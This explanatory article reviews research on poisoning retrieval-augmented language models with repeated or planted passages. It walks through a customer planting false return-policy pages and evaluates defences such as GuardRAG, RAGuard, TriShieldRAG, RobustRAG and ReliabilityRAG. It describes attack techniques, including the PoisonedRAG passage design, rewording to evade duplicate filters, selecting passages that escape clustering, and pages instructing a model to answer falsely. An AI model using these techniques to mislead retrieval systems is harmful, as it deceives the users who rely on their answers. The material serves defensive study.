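| No source | Fine-tuned, with instruction | 21.5 | 9.55 | 11.95 |
| Social media | Original | 3.4 | 33.2 | −29.8 |
| Social media | Fine-tuned, with instruction | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

The shift caused by repetition fell by 79.2% against unattributed records and by 78.3% against social media. In the first case, the model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for government. These figures combine the effects of fine-tuning and the instruction, so they don't show how much each contributed.

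The average preference now stays with the government agency after one repetition, but the agency's remaining lead over social media is only 1.9 points. The heater customer planted four copies, which might still be enough to reverse so small a lead. The training prompts also repeated tables word for word, so the results don't show whether the student would resist paraphrased repetitions.

The training can also weaken real corroboration. Before training, two accounts above a single table had little influence on the model. Afterwards, the model treated two accounts with separate tables more like that case. This helps when one person runs both accounts, but if two customers had independently confirmed the shop's policy, their agreement would lose weight too.

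Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting exact duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, but they argue that real collections are harder to clean and that a filter shouldn't ignore who published each copy. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) propose another option, grouping records by origin before the model sees them.

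### The illusory truth effect

People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the first experiment on it, in 1977, college students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in more than one session, and the students rated these as more likely to be valid, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation, fluency, is that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

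*CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, cites a meta-analysis in which repeating a statement raised its average truth rating by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), a medium-sized effect. The effect persists even when people know that the statement is false. Schuster and colleagues also cite a 1992 study in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source, much as it did in their models.

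Similar behaviour can have different causes, and models don't all behave alike. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models act as social media users and scroll through five short news feeds that all contained the same statement. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth and, in separate runs, for importance, interest and sentiment.

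Repetition raised the truth rating by 0.98 points in Gemma-3-4B and by 1.01 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's importance rating rose even more, so repetition seems to have raised its ratings in general rather than its judgement of truth in particular. Llama-3.1-8B's truth rating rose by only 0.10. GPT-5-nano, the newest of the four, showed no significant change.

Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the 13 models that switched to a repeated claim in the conflict test. A model can therefore rate a statement as barely more true when it is repeated and still choose it over a contradicting one. A developer who tested the shop's assistant only with truth ratings could miss this weakness.

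### Paraphrases and uncontested facts

Exact copies are the easiest to remove, so an attacker has good reason to reword them. In Naphade's GroupQA experiments, paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more often than distinct documents did, which suggests that rewording need not weaken the effect of repetition. All the documents in that comparison opposed the model's initial answer, and none named a source.

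With one or two documents, distinct evidence worked better than paraphrases on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the test, but paraphrases gained more as the number of documents grew. Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus, but the wording may also have played a part. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents came from the web, and earlier work cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models tend to favour text written by language models. A changed answer isn't necessarily an error, because these controversial questions have no agreed answer.

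When Naphade started with one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often, and extra paraphrases soon made little difference. Distinct documents now influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases still had more influence on some smaller models. Keeping the shop's policy page among the retrieved passages would therefore help even if the model doesn't identify the page as official.

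Ross and colleagues seem to contradict all this, since copies barely changed the accuracy of their four models. Paraphrases didn't help either. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71.6% of questions correctly with five paraphrases and 72.6% with the original document alone. But five documents of different genres raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 41.7% to 64.7% when the team removed every document that closely matched the answer's wording, so the gain didn't depend on one of the added documents giving the answer in plainer words.

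Nothing in those prompts contradicted the correct answer, so a wrong answer usually meant that the model had failed to find the fact in the text. A copy is no easier to read than the original, but a document of another genre gives the model a new chance to find the fact. When two claims conflict, the model has already found both and has to choose between them, so a second copy of one can change its choice. Three of the four models that Ross and colleagues tested are also among the 13 that switched to the repeated claim.

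Removing copies is worthwhile because ordinary duplicates add almost nothing to accuracy, while planted ones can determine the answer when sources disagree. But it doesn't stop varied planted pages like those in Chen and colleagues' test.

### Ordinary text, reasoning and newer models

The 13-model experiment is artificial. The models chose between two letters without reasoning first, and the evidence came in tables, which remove differences in style that can matter a great deal. In tests by Ross and colleagues, models answered 80% of questions correctly from a single encyclopedia-style document but only 53% from one written like a social media post, even though GPT-4o could find the answer in either.

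Liu and colleagues found that repetition also sways models when the evidence is ordinary prose. They gave six open-weight models from the Qwen3, Phi-4 and Mistral families real arguments and web passages on disputed questions. Four copies of one piece of evidence moved the models' choices towards its side by 9 to 52 percentage points. When three of the models wrote an answer and a sentence of explanation instead of choosing a letter, copying still moved their answers by 16 to 21 points.

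Reasoning might help if it led a model to notice that two passages have the same author. Naphade found that asking models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But the models were asked to reason after they had already answered, so they may have defended their first choice. Training to reason didn't remove the effect in DeepSeek-R1-8B, which changed its answer in 76.5% of trials with paraphrases and 67.6% with distinct documents.

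Evidence on newer models is mixed. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't rise with repetition, and in Chen and colleagues' search test, extra copies from the same source barely swayed Gemini 3 Flash. Bouleimen and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4o withstood repeated false statements, and other work in which GPT-5 showed a 54.7% shift in its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. A discussion can supply new arguments as well as repetition, so the GPT-5 result doesn't directly show that repetition sways newer models.

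None of these tests on newer models repeated the conflict between one official record and two copies from a single account. They suggest that some newer models are less sensitive to copies, but not that such a model would follow the shop's policy page. The shop's developer could test this by showing the assistant the policy page and one false page, then adding copies of the false page under the same name to see whether the answer changes.

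## Five planted passages per question: PoisonedRAG and the search for suspicious clusters

Schuster and colleagues put the conflicting records into the prompt themselves, but a real attacker first has to get planted text retrieved from a collection that may hold millions of genuine passages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; later published at USENIX Security) showed that five short planted passages per question were enough to make most of the models attacked give the false answer more than 90% of the time.

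Five passages that support the same false answer tend to resemble one another, and several defences treat this resemblance as a warning sign. These defences work well against the original PoisonedRAG attack, but less well when there is only one planted passage or when honest sources agree.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

A planted passage has to rank among the k passages that the system retrieves and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues used a separate part of the text for each condition. The first part matches the question, and the second is a made-up statement of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that gives the false answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as the first part. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can tune the wording to raise the similarity score, but this made little difference to the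 results in most tests.

The two parts work much better together, at least on Natural Questions, a benchmark built on Wikipedia. Passages that contained only the question took all five places in the prompt, but the model gave the false answer 3% of the time. The made-up statements alone took 48% of the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Passages with both parts took 96% of the places and produced it 97% of the time.

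PoisonedRAG targeted 100 short factual questions from each of three benchmarks: Natural Questions (with a collection of 2.7 million passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). The attacker could add text but couldn't read the collection or query the system's model. When the attacker didn't know the retriever either, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively, with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, and on 97%, 93% and 92% with GPT-4.

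These rates count any reply that contains the false answer. When the researchers checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. Some planted passages set the false claim in an alternate universe, and GPT-4 repeated the claim with that qualification before giving the correct answer.

The system retrieved a planted passage for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, so its operator probably wouldn't notice the attack by testing general accuracy.

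### Five passages for five places

PoisonedRAG's main test plants five passages per question, the same number that the prompt holds. The model therefore receives almost no competing evidence, and its instructions tell it to answer from the passages provided. The headline attack success rates mostly measure how often a model follows those instructions when nearly all its evidence is false.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The table shows the attack success rate with PaLM 2.

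| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The heater customer, with four false pages out of five, would be in the fourth row. Even one planted passage among four honest ones succeeded about half the time. One likely reason is that the planted passage answers the question directly, while an honest passage may only be about the same subject. Without any attack, the system answered only 70 to 83% of these questions correctly.

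### Four simple defences

Zou and colleagues first tried removing exact duplicates. Their filter computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each passage, which changes if even one character does, and deletes any passage whose hash has already appeared. The attack success rate did not change on any of the three benchmarks, because GPT-4 had written each passage separately and no two were identical.

Retrieving more passages helps more, because the prompt then also includes text the attacker didn't write. With 50 passages in the prompt, about 10% were planted, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Most of the other 45 passages probably didn't answer the question, so they couldn't outweigh the five that did. The success rate rose again when the attacker planted more passages, and a longer prompt takes more compute to process.

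The team also reworded each question before retrieval, so that the copy of the question inside a planted passage no longer matched exactly. The attack's success rate fell by 6 to 12 percentage points, to between 79% and 93%. Finally, they looked for passages with high perplexity, meaning wording that is hard for a language model to predict. This didn't work because GPT-4's false statements read as smoothly as honest text. Any threshold that removed most of them would also have removed many honest passages.

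### Similarity as a warning sign

A defence that compares meanings can catch passages that a hash can't. Zhou and colleagues proposed one, TrustRAG, in 2025. According to *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), it first groups the retrieved passages by meaning and filters out groups that look like an attack. A language model then assesses what remains and tries to resolve any contradictions. The second step could help with a well-known fact, but a model's training won't have covered a small shop's return policy.

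*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses only the grouping and needs no extra calls to a language model. In one example, the question is what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The correct answer is World's Best Goalkeeper, but five planted passages give World's Best Defender.

GuardRAG first retrieves ten passages instead of five, to bring in more honest evidence. It then removes the lower-ranked of any two passages whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, treating them as near-duplicates. The five planted passages survive this step because their wording differs enough.

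Next, GuardRAG measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances. They run from 0.319 to 0.362 for the five planted passages and from 0.611 to 0.951 for the other five. GuardRAG finds the largest gap between adjacent values and uses its midpoint as the threshold for this question, here (0.362 + 0.611)/2, or about 0.486. It then keeps merging the two closest groups until the average distance between groups exceeds the threshold. Here, the planted passages end up in one cluster and the other passages stay separate. If the midpoint is above 0.702, GuardRAG treats the passages as too spread out and forms no clusters.

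The last step gives each cluster of at least three passages a suspicion score:

suspicion = r × log(n + 1) × 1/(d + ε)

Here r is the similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, n is the number of passages in the cluster, and d is their average distance from the centre. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Halving the distance roughly doubles the score, but going from three passages to five raises it by only 29%. The score therefore depends more on how tightly the passages cluster than on how many there are. GuardRAG deletes the cluster with the highest score and passes the rest to the model, which answered correctly in this example.

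Across three attacks and three benchmarks, the planted passages were closer to one another than to the honest passages in 896 of 900 cases, and in 862 cases they all fell into one cluster. These measurements suggest that clustering can usually separate planted passages from honest ones, as long as the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Mohanty and colleagues argue that it can't, because the attacker has made the planted passages similar to the question.

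### GuardRAG's results and the age of the model

The table gives results when five of the ten retrieved passages are PoisonedRAG passages. Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GuardRAG | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | HotpotQA | 77% | 6% | 30% | 88% |
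| Llama-2-13B | Natural Questions | 80% | 2% | 27% | 86% |
| Llama-2-13B | MS MARCO | 87% | 8% | 23% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 30% | 8% | 73% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 40% | 0% | 63% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | MS MARCO | 23% | 2% | 70% | 88% |

Clustering accounts for most of the drop in attack success, but accuracy also depends on retrieving more passages. In a separate test with three planted passages, Llama-2-13B gave the false answer 76% of the time with five retrieved passages and 74% with ten. With five passages, adding the clustering step cut attack success to 8%, but accuracy reached only 60%, because deleting three of the five leaves little to answer from. With ten passages, the full method cut attack success to 3% and raised accuracy to 86%.

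In the column without a defence, the attack's success depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o resisted the same passages far better than Llama-2-13B did. The models in the PoisonedRAG paper are mostly as old as Llama 2, so its 90% attack success rates are a poor guide to current systems. Chen and colleagues found equally large differences among newer models in their search test.

Jiao and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but reported results only with GuardRAG switched on. In one of those tests, 13% of GPT-5's answers contained the attacker's answer and 99% contained the correct one, so at least 12% contained both. GPT-5 may have mentioned the false claim to reject it, and the scoring would still count this as a successful attack.

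### Too few passages, or honest passages that agree

GuardRAG ignores clusters of fewer than three passages, which protects honest pairs but normally leaves one or two planted passages in the prompt. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one passage per question. Mohanty and colleagues cite success rates of 86 to 98% for it on the same three benchmarks, far above the 44 to 54% for a single PoisonedRAG passage, although the studies' settings differ. Jiao and colleagues tested attacks with three and five planted passages, but not with one.

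The customer's four verbatim copies lead to the same problem. GuardRAG's second step would reduce them to one page, which is too few to form a suspicious cluster. Four reworded pages would probably form a cluster, and GuardRAG would delete them all, so verbatim copying could work better against this defence than rewording.

Honest passages can also form a tight cluster. To test this, Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, without any attack. GuardRAG deleted 36% of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Exact copies didn't cause the same drop in accuracy, because the system had already removed the duplicates.

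An attack can also draw honest passages into the suspicious cluster. One question asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County and four honest ones named Lehigh County, but all nine described the same small town in similar terms. The threshold came out at 0.697, just below the 0.702 limit, and GuardRAG put all nine in one cluster and deleted it, leaving only an irrelevant apartment listing. The model still answered Lehigh County, presumably from what it had learned in training, but the shop's assistant would not have learned its answer that way.

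This suggests an attack that Jiao and colleagues didn't test. The customer could plant several paraphrases of the shop's real policy, along with one false page. If the paraphrases formed the tightest cluster, GuardRAG would delete them, possibly together with the policy page, and leave the false page.

The team tested two attacks designed to make the planted passages less alike, both on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B. In the first, the attacker wrote three passages on one theme and two on another. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them and cut attack success from 76% to 6%. It deletes only one cluster per question, so the two groups must almost always have ended up in the same cluster. In the second, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages, checked them against GuardRAG, and planted the five that were different enough from each other to escape clustering but still likely to be retrieved. GuardRAG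 then cut attack success only from 77% to 23%, and accuracy was 64%. This attacker needs detailed knowledge of the defence, but 23% is a better estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed against GuardRAG than the single-digit rates in the table.

### Removing one passage at a time

Another approach is to measure how much each passage influences the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, generate one answer from all the retrieved passages and then one more for each passage, with that passage left out. With five passages, this takes six answers instead of one. Each passage gets a score:

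A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

Here s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. A passage scores high if removing it changes the answer or makes the model more certain. RAGuard deletes the passage with the highest score and generates the final answer from the rest.

Suppose the assistant retrieves the policy page, one false page and three irrelevant ones, and answers 90 days. Without the false page it answers 30 days, so the false page gets a high score and RAGuard deletes it. But if the assistant had answered 30 days with all five pages, removing the policy page would change the answer, and the same test could delete the true page. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can remove a legitimate passage that contains a fact found nowhere else.

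In tests on Natural Questions, RAGuard cut the attack success rate to zero in every setting. But the attack was weak. At most one of the five passages was planted, and the success rate never exceeded 10.1% even without a defence. Each setting also had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. The team hasn't yet tested RAGuard on PoisonedRAG passages.

The method has a more basic problem when planted passages support each other. With four false pages, removing any one leaves three that still give 90 days, so the answer doesn't change and none of the four stands out. Removing the policy page would remove the only contradiction, which might make the model more certain and could give the policy page the highest score. Kumar and colleagues call such coalitions the main known weakness of their method. They propose repeating the test after each deletion, but haven't reported results for this. Repeated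 deletion would also go wrong from the start if it removed the honest passage first.

GuardRAG needs several similar planted passages to detect an attack, while RAGuard works best when there is only one. Running both might catch more attacks, but they can also fail together because they check the same retrieved passages.

### Three checks that fail together

Mohanty and colleagues designed TriShieldRAG to make an attacker beat three different checks. The first examines each passage on its own for signs of planting, such as a word-for-word copy of the question. The second gives each remaining passage a trust score and drops those below 0.35. The third asks three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) to answer from the passages that are left, and accepts an answer if at least two models give it.

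They tested it with the original PoisonedRAG passages and with an adapted version. The adapted version left out the copy of the question and gave each passage an ordinary title, but kept the same false statements. The table shows average attack success rates over three or four runs.

| Benchmark | Attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
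| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The first check had accounted for nearly all the blocking. The copied question gave each original passage a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking. Without the copied question, all 500 adapted passages got through on Natural Questions. Removing the question lowered the attack's success rate without a defence from 79% to 56% on that dataset, but made little difference on HotpotQA. This attacker didn't optimise the wording, as a stronger one could have.

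The second check should then have helped, because it considers where a passage came from:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for a source marked as poisoned. Relevance is the retriever's score. Consistency measures how many words a passage shares with the other retrieved passages, so repeated text scores higher.

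Suppose the policy page is from an unknown source and scores 0.3 for consistency and 0.6 for relevance. Its trust score is 0.225 + 0.105 + 0.12 = 0.45. A false page from another unknown source shares more words with its three companions and scores 0.7 on both measures, so its trust score is 0.61. The false page would score 0.43 and stay in the prompt even if the system had marked it as poisoned.

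The defence failed even though the planted passages in the experiment carried a label marking them as poisoned, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real system. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, planted passages became more consistent than honest ones once they made up 21% and 25% of the retrieved text, so two out of five were enough. On MS MARCO, this happened at 56%. The team had expected it to happen at 50% on every dataset.

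An approved label would help the policy page more. It adds 0.45 to the score, so the page could never fall below the cut-off. But the false pages would stay in the prompt given to the three models.

The third check depends on the models making different mistakes. Mohanty and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions by fixing the number of adapted passages among the five. In the table, agreement is the average share of the three models that gave the most common answer.

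| Planted passages among the five | Attack success with TriShieldRAG | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all the evidence was false. If they disagree, TriShieldRAG drops the one-third of passages with the lowest trust scores, retrieves again and takes one more vote. This step never runs when the models agree on a wrong answer, but ordinary differences in phrasing trigger it. With no attack, it discarded an honest passage on 11 of 100 questions.

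Mohanty and colleagues also blame these deletions for the higher attack success on Natural Questions, which was 62% with TriShieldRAG and 56% without a defence. Their own controlled test makes this uncertain, because honest passages were rarely discarded once two or more of the five were planted. The voting may also have contributed. The version without a defence used a single model, while TriShieldRAG used a panel of three, and the other two sometimes outvoted Claude when it had the correct answer.

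The three models came from different companies, but their errors weren't independent because they all read the same passages. Mohanty and colleagues now think that voting defences that generate a separate answer from each passage have a sounder basis.

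## Voting across isolated passages: RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG

Each of TriShieldRAG's three models read all the passages, so one planted passage could affect every vote. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, gives each passage its own vote, so a planted passage can change only one. This makes it possible to prove that some answers will survive any attack, as long as few enough of the retrieved passages are planted. ReliabilityRAG (2025) builds on this idea and also uses search rank.

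Neither system checks whether two passages come from the same author, so the heater customer's four copies would get four votes unless an earlier step removed the duplicates.

### One vote per passage

RobustRAG asks the model the question once for each retrieved passage, showing it only that passage. The model replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. The system then combines the answers, a design that Xiang and colleagues call isolate-then-aggregate. For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes.

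Suppose the system retrieves k = 10 passages and the attacker has planted m of them. The planted passages push the m lowest-ranked honest ones out of the top ten. The model's answers for the remaining honest passages don't change, because it reads each one alone. The attacker can add at most m votes to any rival answer, so the leading answer is certain to win if

lead among the remaining honest votes > m

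In the example below, the passages ranked 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 before the attack give 30 days. Passage 4 gives 14 days, from an old policy, and the other four contain no answer.

| Planted passages (m) | Honest votes for 30 days | Honest votes for 14 days | Lead | Guaranteed? | Result if every planted passage gives 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes | 30 days |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes | 30 days, by 5 to 1 |
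| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes | 30 days, by 5 to 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No | 30 days, by 4 to 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No | Tie, 4 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No | 90 days, by 5 to 4 |

The guarantee fails at three planted passages because three votes for 14 days would produce a tie, even though three votes for 90 days wouldn't be enough to win. Researchers call this kind of guarantee certified robustness. It has to cover every possible attack, including ones that this customer has no reason to try and ones by an attacker who knows the model, the defence and the question.

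If all ten honest passages had given 30 days, the guarantee would have held for up to four planted passages and failed at five. Xiang and colleagues argue that this limit applies to any method that relies on the passages alone. Once there are as many planted passages as useful honest ones, even a person couldn't reliably tell which to believe.

### Combining answers in free text

Votes are harder to count when answers word the same claim differently, such as "30 days" and "you have thirty days". RobustRAG has two ways to handle this. The first extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a claim within one page adds no votes. The system keeps the keywords that appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". It then gives the model the question and an alphabetical list of these keywords, without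 the passages.

If seven passages give an answer, the threshold is 1.4, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers and a single false page can't get "90 days" onto the list. But with ten passages, the threshold never exceeds two, so two false pages are always enough. The model then receives both "30 days" and "90 days", with no count of how many passages supported each. A higher threshold keeps out more planted keywords but also removes more legitimate ones.

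The second method combines probabilities as the model writes. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the model calculates probabilities from each passage separately, and the system adds them up. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. Suppose nine honest passages give "30" a total of 5.2 and "14" a total of 1.1. The lead is 4.1, and one planted passage can reduce it by at most 1, to 3.1. The whole answer is guaranteed only if the lead is large enough at every token.

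In long answers, the top candidate for the next word often has only a small lead over the second. RobustRAG can then use the word that the model would choose without any passages, which no planted page can influence. This works for words that follow from grammar or general knowledge, but not for details such as a small shop's return period.

### What RobustRAG achieves

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on questions about current events, with ten passages from Google Search for each. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on 100 questions from the RealtimeQA benchmark. The attack used one planted passage, written in the style of PoisonedRAG, that repeated its false text ten times.

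| Measure | No defence | Keywords | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Accuracy guaranteed against any one planted passage | 0% | 34% | 31% |
| Accuracy under the tested attack | 9% | 64% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 76% | 11% | 3% |

The guaranteed accuracy is only about half the measured accuracy. A cleverer attack might do more damage than the tested one, but it couldn't push accuracy below the guaranteed figure. Multiple-choice questions gave higher guarantees, 69% for Llama-2-7B and 71% for Mistral-7B. With three of the ten passages planted, Mistral-7B's guarantee stayed above 50%.

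Calculating the guarantee requires the honest passages and the correct answer. Researchers have both for a benchmark, but the shop doesn't have them when a customer asks a question. The shop could estimate how often its assistant's answers would be safe, but it couldn't tell whether a particular answer was.

The extra model calls make RobustRAG 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than an undefended system. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage. Quality drops more for long answers than for short ones. When Llama-2-7B wrote biographies, the keyword method lowered its quality score, as judged by another model, from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100. The probability method, when tuned for quality, lowered it only to 70.6.

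### ReliabilityRAG on six passages

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose which passages the model reads. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other. It then looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it compares their highest-ranked passages, then the next highest, until one set ranks better. The model then answers from the passages in the chosen set.

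Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves these six passages:

| Rank | Page | Answer from this page alone | Contradicts ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop's policy | 30 days | 2, 4, 6 |
| 2 | False page | 90 days | 1, 3, 6 |
| 3 | Shop's FAQ | 30 days | 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | False page | 90 days | 1, 3, 6 |
| 5 | Consumer guide | At least 14 days | None |
| 6 | Old forum post | Exactly 14 days | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

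Passage 6 can share a set only with passage 5, so any set containing passage 6 has at most two members. Among the other passages, 1 and 3 can't join 2 and 4, but 5 can join either pair. The largest sets are therefore {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}. The assistant uses the first because it contains the top-ranked passage, so it reads the policy, the FAQ and the guide, and answers "30 days".

If the first false page had outranked the policy page, the same rule would have chosen the false pages. If a third false page had replaced the forum post, rank would not have mattered, because the rule always chooses the largest set and {2, 4, 5, 6} has four members.

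A computer can check all 64 possible sets almost instantly. With 20 passages there are about a million sets, and checking them still takes only milliseconds, but the number of sets doubles with each added passage.

### How contradiction errors affect the guarantee

If the contradiction model makes no mistakes and the honest passages all agree, ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half are planted. In the example above, only two of the six passages were planted, but ReliabilityRAG still needed the tie-break because the honest forum post contradicted the shop.

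Shen and colleagues also prove that, even with an imperfect contradiction model, the chance of selecting any planted passage approaches zero as the number of passages grows, provided at most a fifth of them are planted. But the proof limits how often the model may mark two honest answers as contradictory. This error rate must stay below 6.25% with eight honest passages and below 0.625% with 80, so retrieving more passages makes the condition harder to meet.

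In simulations, planted passages rarely entered the largest set until there were about three of them among ten passages, or about seven among 20. The simulated model wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs as contradictory and missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and planted answers.

Both the proof and the simulations assume these errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies. Four copies of a false page will usually produce the same answer, so if the model misses the contradiction between one copy and the policy page, it will probably miss it for all four.

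An attacker can also try to avoid contradictions. Shen and colleagues planted a passage with instructions to give both the correct answer and the false one, as in "30 or 90 days". When this passage ranked first among 50, the system selected it for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often gave only the correct answer when it read the passage alongside genuine ones.

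ReliabilityRAG acknowledges another possible attack that its proof doesn't cover. A page could instruct the model to answer honestly when it reads the page alone and falsely when it reads the page with other passages. RobustRAG avoids this when each vote uses one passage, because the model never reads two passages together.

### Sampling from larger sets

For larger collections, ReliabilityRAG gives each passage a weight and draws small random samples. In the main tests, it retrieved 50 passages and gave each 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked just above it. It then drew 20 samples of two passages, generated an answer from each sample, and applied the graph method to the 20 answers.

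Let w be the planted passages' share of the total weight. A sample of two is clean, meaning free of planted passages, with probability p = (1 − w)². If p is above one half, the chance that fewer than half of T samples are clean is at most

exp(−2T(p − ½)²)

With w = 0.1 and T = 20, p is 0.81 and the formula gives 0.0214, so the probability that at least half the samples are clean is at least 97.86%. This bound applies to the final answer only if the graph method then makes no mistakes.

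The formula depends on where the planted passages rank as well as how many there are. If the customer's four pages ranked in the bottom four of 50, they would have less than 0.3% of the weight, and on average 99.5% of samples would be clean. If they ranked in the top four, they would have about 35% of the weight, only 43% of samples would be clean, and the guarantee would fail.

### Accuracy and computing cost

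Shen and colleagues compared both systems using GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, one of them planted with false text. They tested only the keyword version of RobustRAG. The first two rows for each system below show the percentage of correct answers, and the biography rows show quality scores out of 100.

| Test | System | No attack | Planted passage ranked 1st | Planted passage ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
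| RealtimeQA | No defence | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Biographies | No defence | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
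| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG lost little accuracy when there was no attack, probably because the model still reads whole passages. RobustRAG helped on RealtimeQA but scored lower than the undefended system on the other two tests, even under attack. If a model already resists a single false passage, reducing the evidence to keywords can lower accuracy more than the attack does.

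In a separate test with Mistral-7B, the attacker controlled the last four of ten passages and filled them with commands to give a false answer. ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. Many of the six other passages were paraphrases, because the team had replaced irrelevant passages with rewordings of relevant ones. This makes the effect of planted passages easier to see, but it also gives the correct answer more votes than an ordinary search would.

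ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds per question with Mistral-7B and ten passages, compared with 0.17 without a defence. When it sampled from 50 passages, it took 1.32 seconds, compared with 0.25 without a defence. Generating the separate answers took up much of the extra time, while finding the largest set took less than a hundredth of a second.

### When the attacker has the majority

Both guarantees hold only up to a certain number or weight of planted passages among those retrieved, so an attacker who publishes a thousand false pages doesn't break them if only one is retrieved. Six pages can be enough if all six are retrieved. In Zou and colleagues' main attack, almost all the passages in the prompt were planted, far more than either system can withstand.

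The honest majority must also consist of passages that answer the question. In Shen and colleagues' original search results, only 26% of the passages for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Other passages may have given the answer in different words, but at these rates only two or three in ten would vote for it. The customer's four pages could outvote them without being a majority of the ten.

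Xiang and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that only a few passages in web search results are planted, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that planting enough text to take over the results would be too expensive. But Tang and colleagues mapped a network of paid articles that shows bulk publishing is affordable, although the articles weren't all written to answer one question.

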